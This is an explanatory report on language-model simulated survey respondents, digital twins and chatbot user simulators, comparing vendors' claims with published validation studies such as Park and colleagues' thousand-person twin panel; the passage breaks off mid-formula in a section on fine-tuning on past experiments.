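# Simulated customers and simulated chatbot users: what they are sold to replace, and what validation has been published

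## What simulated users are and where they are used

A simulated user is software, now almost always a language model, that takes a person's place in a survey, an interview or a conversation with a chatbot. Market researchers use simulated users to get answers without recruiting anyone, and AI developers use them to hold conversations with unfinished chatbots. The two practices developed separately, but both now work by telling a language model to act as someone else. In both cases, the buyer has to find out whether the model behaves like the people it replaces.

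Before making a product, a consumer-goods company usually shows the idea to a panel of consumers and asks how likely they would be to buy it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, put that question to language models. They used 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human respondents. For each respondent, they told a model to answer as a consumer with the same demographic details, showed it the picture of the product idea, and converted its short written reply into a rating. The simulated averages tracked the human averages about 90% as closely as one half of the human panel tracked the other half. The team works for Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, the consultancy that developed the method, so both employers had a reason to want it to succeed.

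OpenAI's *Parloa builds service agents customers want to talk to* (2026) describes a Berlin company that sells automated telephone agents to large businesses. Before a new agent takes calls, one language model plays the caller and another runs the agent. Staff inspect the conversations, change the agent's instructions and try again, while automated checks grade whether the agent completed the task. OpenAI supplies the models and published the account as a customer story, so although it is good evidence that companies work this way, it is weak evidence that the tests predict what real callers will do. Salesforce (2025) announced a similar environment, eVerse, for training agents as well as testing them, and says its voice agent went through thousands of simulated conversations before launch.

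### How a language model comes to answer as someone else

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text (strictly, to each token, which is a word or part of one). *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". The program picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text, and repeats until it has a sentence or a page. Its output therefore depends on the text it started from, which is called the prompt.

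A persona prompt uses this dependence. Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* shows one for a diet survey. The prompt tells the model that it is taking part in the survey, adds a demographic profile, and asks for everything eaten and drunk in the past 24 hours. The model returns a list of foods and drinks with weights, including 77 g of sweet tea with lemon, 150 g of grilled chicken breast and an apple. This is the kind of list that the model's training makes likely after a description of that kind of person, not a record of what anyone ate.

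A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor chatbot, since it may follow a question with three more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they show it examples of good replies and often add reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many responses, a scoring rule gives each a number called the reward, and small adjustments to the model make high-scoring kinds of response more frequent. Training a model to hold a conversation this way requires someone or something to play the user many thousands of times. Few companies can hire people for that, but simulated users can fill the role. They can also help write the examples. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which documents the development of one such assistant, describes generating conversations in which the user breaks a complex goal into steps over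 several messages, because real users rarely state the whole goal at once.

Post-training can produce a model that is a reliable assistant but is poor at simulating a varied group of people. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a case in which the correct split of answers was 70% A and 30% B. When prompted to describe the split, a post-trained model gave exactly those figures. When prompted 200 times for a single answer, it gave A every time. A company that "surveyed" 200 copies of this model would conclude that B had no supporters, even though it could have learned the correct split by asking the model to describe it.

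Giving each copy a different persona helps less than one might hope. When Maier and colleagues asked their personas for only a number, the models mostly chose 3, the middle of the scale, whereas most of the human panel had chosen 4 or 5. The researchers used the written replies to avoid this problem.

### Respondents, twins and conversation partners

A simulated respondent answers questions as a persona, which usually describes a type of person, and people of the same type can differ widely. Gligorić gives the example of women aged 66 to 70 in an American nutrition survey who share a weight band and an ethnic group and follow no special diet. Their actual intake on a given day ranges from about 500 to about 2,500 kilocalories. A model given only the profile cannot tell these women apart, even though Gligorić reports that simulations can come within 5% of the average for the whole population.

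A digital twin is meant to close that gap. It is built from data about one real person, such as a long interview or a record of past answers, so a tester can put the same new question to both the twin and the person and compare their answers. Vendors use the term more loosely. According to The Next Web's *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026), the pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 "agentic twins" from the startup Simile to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile's two-hour interviews covered 1,000 people, and the polling company Gallup helped add input from a few million more. A buyer should ask whether each of the 400,000 twins represents one real person, because any that does not is a simulated respondent with a detailed persona and cannot be checked against an individual.

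A user simulator has a harder job, because it takes part in a conversation and changes where the conversation goes. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, define the task as a probability:

P(next user message | conversation so far)

The assistant's next reply depends on that message, and the following user message depends on the reply, so the probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of each message given the ones before it. An unrealistic user message can therefore affect the rest of the conversation, whereas an odd survey answer usually spoils one data point. For example, if a simulated customer volunteers the account number, the order date and the exact fault in the first message, every later turn is easier than it would have been with a person.

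A generally capable language model isn't necessarily good at simulating users. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that ordinary language models substantially distort the difficulty of the interaction when they play the user. Agents that practised with a small, purpose-built simulator did better than agents that practised with OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine other user models. Those nine were also simulated, so the result doesn't show how the agents would perform with people.

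### From rule-based callers to a simulated town

User simulators predate today's chatbots. In the 2000s, designers of telephone information systems needed conversations to train a system, but nobody could converse with it until it worked. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, published by Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues in 2007, offered a solution that needed no language model or training data. Its simulated caller has a goal, such as finding a central bar that serves beer and getting its name, address and phone number. The caller also has an agenda, a stack of things still to say, and always says what is on top. If the system offers a wine bar, a rule puts "no, beer" on top of the stack, and the caller says that next. Once the system has supplied everything the caller wants, the caller says goodbye.

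The same work is a good first example of reinforcement learning. The system earned 20 points for a successful conversation and lost one point per turn, so a success in six turns was worth 14. It started by choosing its moves at random and practised on 60,000 simulated conversations. Its average score levelled off at about 14 after roughly 25,000 of them. Schatzmann and colleagues then tested the system with 40 people, and 145 of 160 conversations ended with a correct recommendation, although the speech recogniser got about three words in ten wrong. Only this test with people could show that the simulated caller, though crude, was good enough for the task of finding a restaurant in a fictitious town.

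It remained hard to tell how closely a simulated caller resembled a real one. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) notes that there was no widely accepted measure, and *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) calls the gap between simulators and humans the major limitation of training a dialogue system with simulated users.

Research on simulated survey respondents began with Argyle and colleagues, who coined the term "silicon sample". They took thousands of real participants in American election surveys, wrote a short first-person backstory for each from survey data such as age, race, party and churchgoing, and had the language model GPT-3 complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for". For 2012, the model's average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney was 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among the respondents. Across three elections, the model's choice between the two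 candidates matched each respondent's reported vote in 85% to 89% of cases.

Agreement reached 97% for strong partisans but was between 53% and 62% for pure independents, where random guessing would score about 50%. The strong partisans' backstories included their party, and anyone who knows that a voter is a strong Republican can guess their vote. Argyle and colleagues disclaimed any ability to simulate a specific individual and proposed silicon samples mainly as a cheap way to try out research before doing it with people. One of their three studies cost $29 to run on GPT-3.

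*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a later model, GPT-5.4, with two ways of generating a sample and found that both results still "diverge meaningfully" from the human sample. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on a European survey in which the simulated national averages were unrelated to the real ones until the prompt named the country. Naming it raised the median correlation to 0.52, though the correlation varied widely between questions.

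### Believable and accurate are different tests

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), the best-known simulation of this kind, was designed to be believable. It placed 25 characters in a small computer-game town, each starting with a one-paragraph biography. Software around the language model kept a record of everything that happened to each character, retrieved relevant entries, drew general conclusions from them and planned the character's day. The researchers gave one character the idea of a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 characters had the party in memory, and five of the 12 invited guests turned up.

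To evaluate the system, 100 people watched replays of the characters' lives and ranked sets of interview answers by how believable they found them. The full system rated highest, at 29.89, followed by answers that human crowdworkers had written in character (22.95) and answers from a version of the software with no access to its diary (21.21). These ratings measure believability and could not measure accuracy, because the characters had no real counterparts to compare them with.

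Park and colleagues recommended that designers use such agents to complement human participants rather than replace them. Joon Sung Park now runs Simile. According to The Next Web, the company sells its twins as something to survey in place of traditional market research.

Argyle and colleagues tested both believability and accuracy. For the believability test, they showed people lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans. The readers judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists to be human work, a difference well within chance. The accuracy test, which compared votes, was the one that revealed the problem with independents.

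A simulation can reproduce the spread of human ratings and still be poor at predicting which products people prefer. When Maier and colleagues removed the demographic details from their prompts, the spread of ratings looked more like the human data than before, with the same average of 4.0. But the agreement on which products people preferred fell from 92% of the attainable level to 50%. The simulated panel would have looked realistic on a chart but been little use for choosing between products.

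Interviews are, if anything, more seductive. Lewis and Sauro, in *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*, describe a study in which 19 researchers repeated one of their own recent interview projects with a language model in place of the participants. The researchers were sceptical at first, then surprised at how similar the stories sounded, and only after several exchanges did they notice how little context and depth lay behind them. (Lewis and Sauro's firm, MeasuringU, sells user research, so simulated participants are a potential competitor.)

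### What people say, what they do and how they react

It also matters what is being predicted, and nearly every figure above concerns what people say rather than what they do. The human data in the Colgate-Palmolive test were answers to a hypothetical question. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that nobody compared those answers with actual shopping. Argyle and colleagues matched votes that people reported to an interviewer, and even the diet survey records what people remember eating.

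Predicting what people will do is a separate target from predicting what they will say, and it is often the one the client cares about. CVS Health wants patients to take their medicine, but a patient can sincerely say in a survey that he will and then not take it. A simulation that reproduced his answer perfectly would be wrong about his behaviour. Testing a claim about behaviour requires records of behaviour, such as sales, refills and cancellations.

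The third target is how people react as an interaction unfolds, which is what a chatbot developer needs. The right response depends on what the assistant has just done, and users may not put all of their reaction in writing. Naous and colleagues observe that a user who sees that a reply is incomplete will often rephrase the request without complaining. Even the written reaction is hard to measure. They cite an analysis in which users pushed back against an assistant's output 44% of the time, with corrections or interruptions. In their own logs of people using ChatGPT, an automated labeller found criticism in 14% of the user messages that followed a reply. The two figures come from different conversations and counting methods. A simulator that objects one time in seven would match the second figure but object far too rarely to match the first.

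## Working out what a product claims to replace

Sales material often leaves it unclear whether a product predicts what people will say or what they will do. Synthetic Users (2026), which sells simulated interviews and surveys, shows a sample result in its client guide. Asked "How likely are you to switch your main bank in the next 12 months?", 14% of 2.4 million simulated British adults answer "very likely" and 23% "somewhat likely". This could mean that a survey of real British adults would also find 37% likely to switch, which a client could check within days by running one. But the guide also offers to "predict how a whole market will behave". If the 37% is a forecast of how many people will switch, a client would have to wait a year and count the accounts that moved to check it.

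To make either claim testable, the client has to write down the population, the exact question or action, how large a miss would count as failure, and which cheaper method the simulation has to beat. For bank switching, the cheaper method could be to assume that last year's switching rate will continue. The 2.4 million respondents add very little, because a larger sample doesn't correct a model that misrepresents bank customers. Random error on a sample of that size is below a tenth of a percentage point, but this only measures how closely a second run of the same model would match the first.

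### Five claims and the evidence for each

Vendors' claims range from helping to draft questions, through screening ideas before human research, replacing a survey or interview, and replacing an experiment, to predicting behaviour better than people's own answers do. The stronger the claim, the more a client stands to lose if the simulation is wrong.

Drafting a questionnaire is the safest use, because people still supply all the answers used in the results. A researcher tries the draft on simulated respondents and rewrites any question that proves confusing. Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* lists this kind of pre-testing among the uses in which Gallup sees potential. To test whether a simulation can find faults, a client could run it on an old questionnaire whose faults were discovered when people answered it, then count how many it catches and how many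 false alarms it raises.

Screening is riskier because it discards ideas. Qualtrics' *A new way to get research insights*, a post by the survey software company, suggests testing five concepts with simulated respondents and then the top two with people. If the simulation rejects the concept people would have liked most, nobody finds out, because people never see it. The client can estimate this risk from past projects in which people rated all five concepts. Picking two of the five at random would keep people's favourite 40% of the time, so a useful screen has to keep it far more often.

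A vendor that offers to replace a survey has to show that its figures match people's answers about as closely as a second survey of people would. The comparison should use held-out questions, whose human answers were not available to the simulation or its developers. It should also cover the client's own kind of customer, since an accurate national average can hide large errors about a small group. For interviews, validation should check whether simulated conversations produce the same needs and complaints as real ones, including those the researchers did not expect, and how many false ones they add.

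An experiment is harder to replace than a survey because it measures a difference. Suppose a shop shows a lower price to a random half of its visitors, and 23% of them buy, compared with 20% of the other half. A simulation that predicted 22% for both groups would be off by only one point and two points, which many people would consider accurate for a survey, but it would miss the whole effect of the price cut. Good survey results therefore don't establish that a product can replace an experiment. To establish that, the vendor has to predict the direction and size of effects in experiments whose results its model could not have seen, including experiments in which the change made no difference.

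The most ambitious claim is that a simulation predicts behaviour better than people's own answers do. Testing this requires three figures for the same population: what people said they would do, what the simulation predicted and what people did. It also requires many cases, because a vendor can pick out one impressive case after the results are in. Finally, the simulation has to beat a simple correction to people's answers. If twice as many customers said they would buy the last product as bought it, a company can halve the survey figure for the next one without using a simulation.

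### What the main sellers promise

Simile sells software for questioning simulated customers, employees or other groups. Its chief executive, Joon Sung Park, describes the process in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Simulating Humans at Scale*. The client names a population, Simile and partners such as Gallup question real people who belong to it, and Simile builds agents from their answers. The client can then ask the agents about other subjects. Park says Simile is also training a model on many randomized experiments to predict the result of any such experiment. *The Simulation Company*, Simile's launch statement from February 2026, makes the broader promise of a model that predicts behaviour "in any situation, at any scale".

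Simile's clients and partners describe a more limited use. On the company's website, the head of user research at the finance app Wealthfront says that talking to simulated customers helps the team find areas for further research. Marlar and Ritter write that Gallup wants to learn whether simulation can "deepen, not replace" its understanding of people, and that it will not use simulated responses in its published population estimates. Gallup has interests on both sides because it sells surveys of people and is also Simile's partner. It is still measuring how fast accuracy falls as questions move away from the topics of the original interviews, how well the agents reproduce differences between demographic groups, and how quickly the agents go out of date.

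CVS Health says the 400,000 twins that Simile supplied to it are based on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants. So there may well be a real person behind each twin, but the average is only about seven responses per person, far less than a two-hour interview would provide.

Aaru makes the boldest claim of these sellers, that its simulations are "more accurate than any survey or traditional research". It offers to predict which product concept people will adopt, how demand would change in a recession and which spokesperson would best calm a crisis. According to Aaru's *How a simulation works*, the software uses public statistics and licensed records of transactions, visits to places, searches and media use. It learns which traits occur together, to avoid unlikely combinations such as classrooms full of retirees, and then generates thousands of artificial people.

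Aaru's simulations work by asking simulated people questions, although its advertising contrasts simulating people with asking them. In the company's worked example, a grocer wants to promote its own brand. Simulated shoppers answer multiple-choice questions about which claims would make them try it and at which prices they would still choose it. Their answers need checking against sales, as real shoppers' answers would. Aaru is more careful on the page with this example than in its advertising. There it defines validation as evidence that a system is reliable for a specific purpose under specific conditions, and it disclaims any ability to predict one person's next act.

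Aaru's main evidence is a simulated rerun of a survey of wealthy investors by the consultancy EY. Aaru treats agreement with the survey as a sign of accuracy, but where the two disagreed, it argues that the simulation came closer to what investors do. Both arguments could be right, but anyone who accepts both can detect an error only where someone has recorded what investors did. Aaru compared 53 questions but cites such records for only two topics, whether heirs keep their parents' adviser and whether investors use a single provider. It also quotes EY, which calls simulation "a powerful complement" to traditional research.

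Artificial Societies sells surveys, interviews and focus groups with networks of 200 to 3,500 simulated people, and promises answers within 24 hours. It bases the simulated people on "real-world observations", a phrase that could cover almost any data. Its selling point is access to people who rarely answer surveys, such as investors, regulators and lawmakers. Simulation would be most useful for these groups, but it is also hardest to check, because a client who could recruit enough regulators for a comparison would have less need of the product. The company also models how opinions spread through a group, which a single survey cannot confirm.

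All this comes from a comparison that Artificial Societies wrote of itself and Simile, so the description of Simile comes from a competitor. For instance, Artificial Societies lists investors as an audience that Simile does not cover, but Simile says that companies use its product to rehearse earnings calls, which are held largely for investors.

On its home page, Synthetic Users calls its product "a discovery co-pilot, not a replacement for real research". The company claims more in the guide with the bank-switching example, where it describes its simulated people as "decision-grade" and says that "nobody re-recruits a panel" when a client's data change. It still leaves the "final insight" to real people. The product combines language models from several developers with a personality profile for each respondent and, optionally, the client's own documents. In the sample transcript on the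 home page, a 29-year-old product manager from Austin describes a night shift on a hospital ward. The mismatch may be a mistake made in building the web page, but it is a good reason to ask for full transcripts before buying.

StatSocial's *Digital Twins grounded in real behavior* advertises surveys and focus groups without recruiting or scheduling, for uses that include gauging demand for new products. StatSocial links public social media profiles to household and offline data. On this page it claims to cover more than 150 million American adults, and in its launch announcement it claims more than 219 million. It says it builds each twin from one real person's behaviour, but it checks the results against published figures from organizations such as Pew and Gallup, which tests the group's average rather than the individual twins.

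StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* promises "Probability-panel accuracy. Synthetic panel speed." Pollsters choose the members of a probability panel at random from the whole population, and such panels are usually the most trustworthy and the most expensive. StatSocial's own comparison lists a typical error of 1 to 3 percentage points for probability panels and an error of 3.3 points for its digital twins, so the slogan slightly overstates the result.

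Established research firms usually sell simulated respondents alongside real ones. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Qualtrics introduced simulated panels of American consumers in March 2026, using a language model it had trained further for market research. Lewis and Sauro say the model was trained on millions of survey responses. SiliconANGLE describes the panels as built on more than 200 million research respondents, but Qualtrics uses that number for the real people its clients can survey, so it doesn't show how many people's answers went into the model. PureSpectrum (2025), which supplies training data to Qualtrics, reported that hundreds of organizations were using the Qualtrics panel service. That service also includes human panels, so the figure doesn't show how many clients had bought simulated answers.

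Ipsos' *Transforming Research Through Synthetic Data* presents the research company's approach as human intelligence plus artificial intelligence, but it also says that digital twins can give responses "statistically indistinguishable from real participants", which would make them a replacement. Responses can meet that description and still differ noticeably. If 50 of 100 real people like a product and 40 of 100 simulated people do, a standard statistical test does not distinguish the two groups, despite the ten-point gap. A client therefore needs to know the size of the differences and the number of respondents. Ipsos is working with a Stanford University laboratory to build and validate panels of digital twins.

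A seller's promise not to replace human research doesn't show how much it claims its product can do. Human8's *Making sense of synthetic data* says that AI builds on real people's experiences and does not replace them, but the research agency also proposes using synthetic data to "anticipate future outcomes". BCG's *Want Consumer Insights Faster* says that simulated panels cannot replace traditional market research, then recommends them for predicting the impact of price changes. The effect of a price change is a question for an experiment, and answering it requires stronger evidence than many surveys do. Development Corporate's *Synthetic Users in 2026*, an analysis by another consultancy, advises against using simulated respondents for pricing at all.

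The table takes the strongest claim that each seller makes and suggests evidence that would test it.

| Seller | Strongest claim | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Simile | Predicting behaviour in any situation, including the results of experiments | Predictions of the size of an effect, recorded before the experiment ended |
| Aaru | Predicting behaviour better than surveys do | Survey answers, predictions and later behaviour for every question in a study |
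| Artificial Societies | Replacing surveys and interviews of people who are hard to recruit | Answers from real members of the same audience |
| Synthetic Users | Predicting how a whole market will behave | Sales or switching records from after the prediction |
| StatSocial | Replacing surveys and gauging demand for new products | New questions that a probability panel answers at the same time, and later sales |
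| Qualtrics | Replacing some surveys and screening ideas for others | Past projects in which people rated every idea, including those the simulation would reject |
| Ipsos | Replacing surveys in a wide range of research | The size of the differences in every kind of research tested, including the failures |

### Funding and prices

Investors are putting large sums behind the higher claims. Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, The Next Web reported, less than six months after raising $100 million. Index Ventures, one of its backers, confirmed the amount in *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *Simile Raises $200 Million for AI Digital Twin Service*, the money will help Simile develop a "confidence model" that predicts how accurate each simulation will be. Clients could test this model by checking whether the simulations with the highest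 predicted accuracy come closest to human results.

Aaru raised money in December 2025 at a headline valuation of $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*, notes that some investors paid a lower price, so the average valuation was lower. She also cites a report that Aaru's annual recurring revenue, the income it can expect to repeat each year, was still under $10 million, less than 1% of the headline valuation. The valuation reflects hopes of growth and is not evidence that the simulations work.

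Simile charges partly by the number of agents. "The larger the panel, the higher the price," Park told reporters, according to The Next Web. This pricing makes sense for a human survey, where each extra respondent costs money and adds information, but an extra agent adds information only if it is based on data about another person. Synthetic Users charges $2 to $60 per interview and says an interview through a traditional agency costs more than $100. Qualtrics sells credits by subscription instead of charging for each project.

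### What researchers think

Professional researchers are more willing to accept the lower claims than the higher ones. User Interviews' *The State of Synthetic Users* surveyed 150 researchers in May 2026 and found that 47% were sceptical and wanted more evidence, 24% were cautiously optimistic, and 17% opposed using simulated users in research at all. The most widely accepted use was designing surveys and screening questionnaires (46%), then usability testing (34%) and early-stage research (32%), while 21% considered no use appropriate.

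Eighty percent of the respondents used AI regularly in their work, so distrust of AI in general doesn't explain these answers. Their most common worry was the quality and accuracy of the findings (88%), and 79% worried that colleagues would trust the findings too much. About 63% said their teams had no guidance on using simulated users.

User Interviews recruits human research participants, so simulated ones threaten its business. It found its respondents through its newsletter, its own product, social media and professional networks, which probably brought in many people who already work with human participants. But it published the data, and Development Corporate did its own count. 8% of respondents regularly used tools that generate simulated participants, and another 21% had tried them once or twice. One person in 150 accepted simulated users as a standalone method. The title of that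 analysis says that only 8% "trust" simulated participants, but the 8% figure measures regular use.

Qualtrics, which sells simulated panels, reported very different results. Development Corporate cites a Qualtrics finding that 69% of market researchers had used synthetic responses, with 87% satisfaction. The User Interviews sample consisted almost entirely of people who study how customers use products, so both surveys may be right about the groups they sampled. Neither measures how accurate simulated responses are. About seven in ten of the User Interviews respondents had never tried a simulated participant, and the satisfied users in the Qualtrics survey may never have compared the answers with real people's.

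## Building a simulated survey respondent

Anyone who builds a simulated survey has to choose a population, decide what to tell the model about each person in it, ask the question, turn the output into an answer, and then weight and add up the answers. Most public research concerns what to tell the model, but a mistake in any other step can also spoil the result.

### From a population to a percentage

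The easiest population to use is a copy of a real sample. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* describes how Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, had a language model fill in the opinions of 2,000 American adults the company had surveyed, based on their demographic traits. Builders without such a sample can generate simulated people from public statistics, as Aaru does. Digital twins require real people who agree to supply their data, so a panel of twins has the same recruitment problems as any other panel.

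Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built a well-documented panel of digital twins for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, which they have since heavily revised and retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They hired a recruitment firm to find American adults in roughly the national proportions, but only 2.3% of the 1,052 people who finished had no high-school diploma, against a target of 10.6%, and 35% were Democrats, against a target of 27%.

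For each person, the researchers gave the model the information they were testing, along with up to four survey questions and the possible answers, and told it to predict how that person had answered. The model had to return one of the listed answers word for word. In a trial with 64 of the participants, the highest reasoning setting cost 3.8 times as much as the medium one and was no more accurate.

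Fixed options make the output easy to count, but a model that always returns the most likely one hides minority answers, as with the model that answered A all 200 times when the correct split was 70 to 30. A builder can instead average the model's probabilities, as Argyle and colleagues did with votes, or convert written replies into ratings, as Maier and colleagues did. Running the simulation again adds little variety. When Park and colleagues simulated 200 people twice, the simulations gave the same answer about 95% of the time, while the people repeated their own answers 80% of the time.

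Weighting corrects for groups that are too small or too large in the sample. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so each participant without a diploma would count 4.6 times (10.6 / 2.3). The twins of only 24 people would then make up more than a tenth of the result. The simulations were least accurate for this group and for the poorest households, so weighting would give more influence to some of the worst answers.

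### What to tell the model about each person

In a 2026 study for Verasight, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested four ways to build a digital twin. The Park study has the advantage of comparing different kinds of information about the same people.

Each participant first talked for about two hours with an automated voice interviewer, which asked 99 questions adapted from the American Voices Project, a sociological study. The questions covered subjects from childhood to household bills. After each reply, a language model decided whether to ask a follow-up or move on. The average participant got 82 follow-ups and spoke about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion. They also took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in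 five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, for the main simulations. The table shows how often the simulations based on each kind of information exactly matched the person's own answer on the General Social Survey.

| Information about the person | Answers predicted exactly |
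|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller open model fine-tuned on participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The self-written paragraph, which is close to what many people mean by a persona, did no better than five demographic facts. Interviews and survey answers each added about nine points, and the two together added about twelve. Surveys take less time, with a median of 55 minutes for the survey part of the first session. But the two give partly different information. The interviews were more useful for predicting answers about work, religion and well-being, and the survey answers were more useful for predicting attitudes.

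A two-hour interview can also contain some of the survey answers. The researchers found 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview script, such as whether the person's mother had worked, and left them out of the scoring. Including them would have raised the interview-based simulation's measured accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4% without making the simulation any better. Of the 150 remaining questions, about one in ten had its answer stated in the transcript, and another three in ten had an answer that could be inferred from it. For example, someone who has been on disability benefits for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work. On the other questions, simulations based on the interview were still five points more accurate than those based on demographics, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

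Some of the accuracy depends on timing, because the survey answers in the prompt came from the same session as the answers the model had to predict. When the researchers scored the predictions against answers from two weeks later, accuracy with the combined data fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, while accuracy with demographics hardly changed. Clients normally question a twin some time after its data were collected, so the lower figure is probably more relevant.

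The 75.2% needs separate treatment because the model had been trained on other people's answers to the same questions it was tested on. The researchers took Qwen3.5-27B, a model anyone can download, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on examples of the task. They trained it on some participants' answers and tested it on other participants. A client with a new question would have no such answers to train on. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 69.0% with the same interviews and surveys. Fine-tuning with only demographic information reached 62.2%, so the extra training did not make up for knowing less about each person.

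Park and two co-authors founded Simile, and another co-author holds shares in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. The participants consented only to academic use, so Simile's products do not include these 1,052 twins.

### Eight ways the answers were distorted

A simulation can predict many individual answers correctly and still give a misleading picture of the group. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions, drawing on earlier work that included a critical Columbia University-led study of digital twins. The table compares simulations given only demographics with those given both interviews and surveys.

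| Distortion | Demographics | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answers are off (gap in standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Answers vary too little (spread relative to people's) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Answers fall on the wrong options (average distance in steps along the scale) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Answers to different questions are too closely linked (average correlation) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
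| A single underlying factor explains too much (share of variation) | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Attitudes follow ideology too closely (average correlation) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Experiments have effects that are too large (ratio to people's) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Choices in games lean too far towards making money (share of the stake) | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The researchers call the last of these hyper-rationality. Richer data closed between 46% and 64% of the gap to the human figure on the other seven measures, but closed none of the gap on hyper-rationality. The median across all eight was 53.5%.

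A chart of the answers to a single question would show wrong averages, narrow spreads and misplaced answers. The overly strong correlations between answers to different questions are harder to notice, and they matter most to a client who divides customers into segments. Real people hold combinations of opinions that don't fit together neatly. If simulated people are too consistent, the segments will look more distinct than they are, and customers with unusual combinations of views will be too rare.

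The exaggerated effects are a serious problem for anyone who wants to simulate an experiment. In one of the five experiments, people imagined themselves as typists and decided whether to offer a potential client a free sample. Half imagined that they needed the money, and half that they were in a strong position. The choices of the two groups of people differed modestly. When the simulations had only demographics, all 513 in one group chose the same option, and just one of the 539 in the other group did. Simulations that used interviews and surveys were less extreme, but the effect was still about five times too large.

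Such exaggeration would also lead a researcher to plan a human study that is too small. For the four experiments with a clear human effect, the interview simulations implied that 3 to 20 participants per group would be enough, but the effects in real people were small enough to require 21 to 145. The simulations ranked the five effects in roughly the right order of size, with a correlation of 0.92, but five experiments are too few for that to be strong evidence.

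### Why richer data didn't help with the games

Of the study's measures, the games come closest to behaviour with consequences. In one, each of four players gets $4 and decides how much to put in a common pot. The organizers double the pot and share it equally, so a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they put in. People contributed 74% of their money on average. Simulated players contributed 56%, whether the model had only demographics or also had interviews and surveys. With no information about the player, the model contributed 50%, which suggests that the personal data barely changed its default behaviour.

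Richer data brought the simulated cooperation rate close to the human rate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate and each can earn more by refusing. People cooperated 64% of the time, compared with 98% for simulations given demographics and 70% for those given the combined data. But the richer data didn't make the simulations better at predicting individuals. Across the five games, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average human choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21.

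The interviews contain little that bears on the games. No participant said how they would play, and a model that read the transcripts found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues also suggest that interviews show the values people express but not how they act when generosity costs them money. Fine-tuning cut the error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned model did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. It also gave too much, contributing 90% to the common pot.

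### What changed after the 2024 version

The 2024 version reported that the twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. This normalized accuracy is the twins' raw accuracy, 68.9%, divided by the 81.3% that people achieved when they retook the survey. The twins used an older model, GPT-4o, and the score included the 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. Without those questions, GPT-4o correctly predicts 65.6% of survey answers using the interviews, about four percentage points fewer than Opus 5.5.

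The conclusion about interviews and surveys has also changed. In 2024, interviews clearly beat surveys, but the comparison covered only 100 participants. It also withheld every survey answer in the same category as the question the model had to predict, whereas the current test withholds only the answers to the questions in the prompt. The current test is closer to a client returning to a subject that the original survey covered. The 2024 test is closer to a client asking twins about a new subject, so buyers who plan to do that shouldn't assume that surveys will do as well as interviews.

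The 2024 version also reported that interviews made the simulations more equally accurate across racial and ideological groups. In the current version, interviews alone don't significantly narrow the accuracy gap between ideological groups, and they widen the gap between racial groups from 1.8 to 3.6 points. Simulations that use both interviews and survey answers have an ideological gap of 5.2 points, compared with 7.9 for those that use demographics.

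### Training on past experiments

Besides using interviews to improve the prompt, the other main approach is to train the model on what people did in earlier studies. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset for this, SocSci210, with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, all on samples meant to represent the American population. Park and another of Simile's founders co-wrote the paper.

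Each training example contains a person's demographic details, the version of the experiment that the person saw, a question and the person's answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of

−log P(actual answer | person, version, question)

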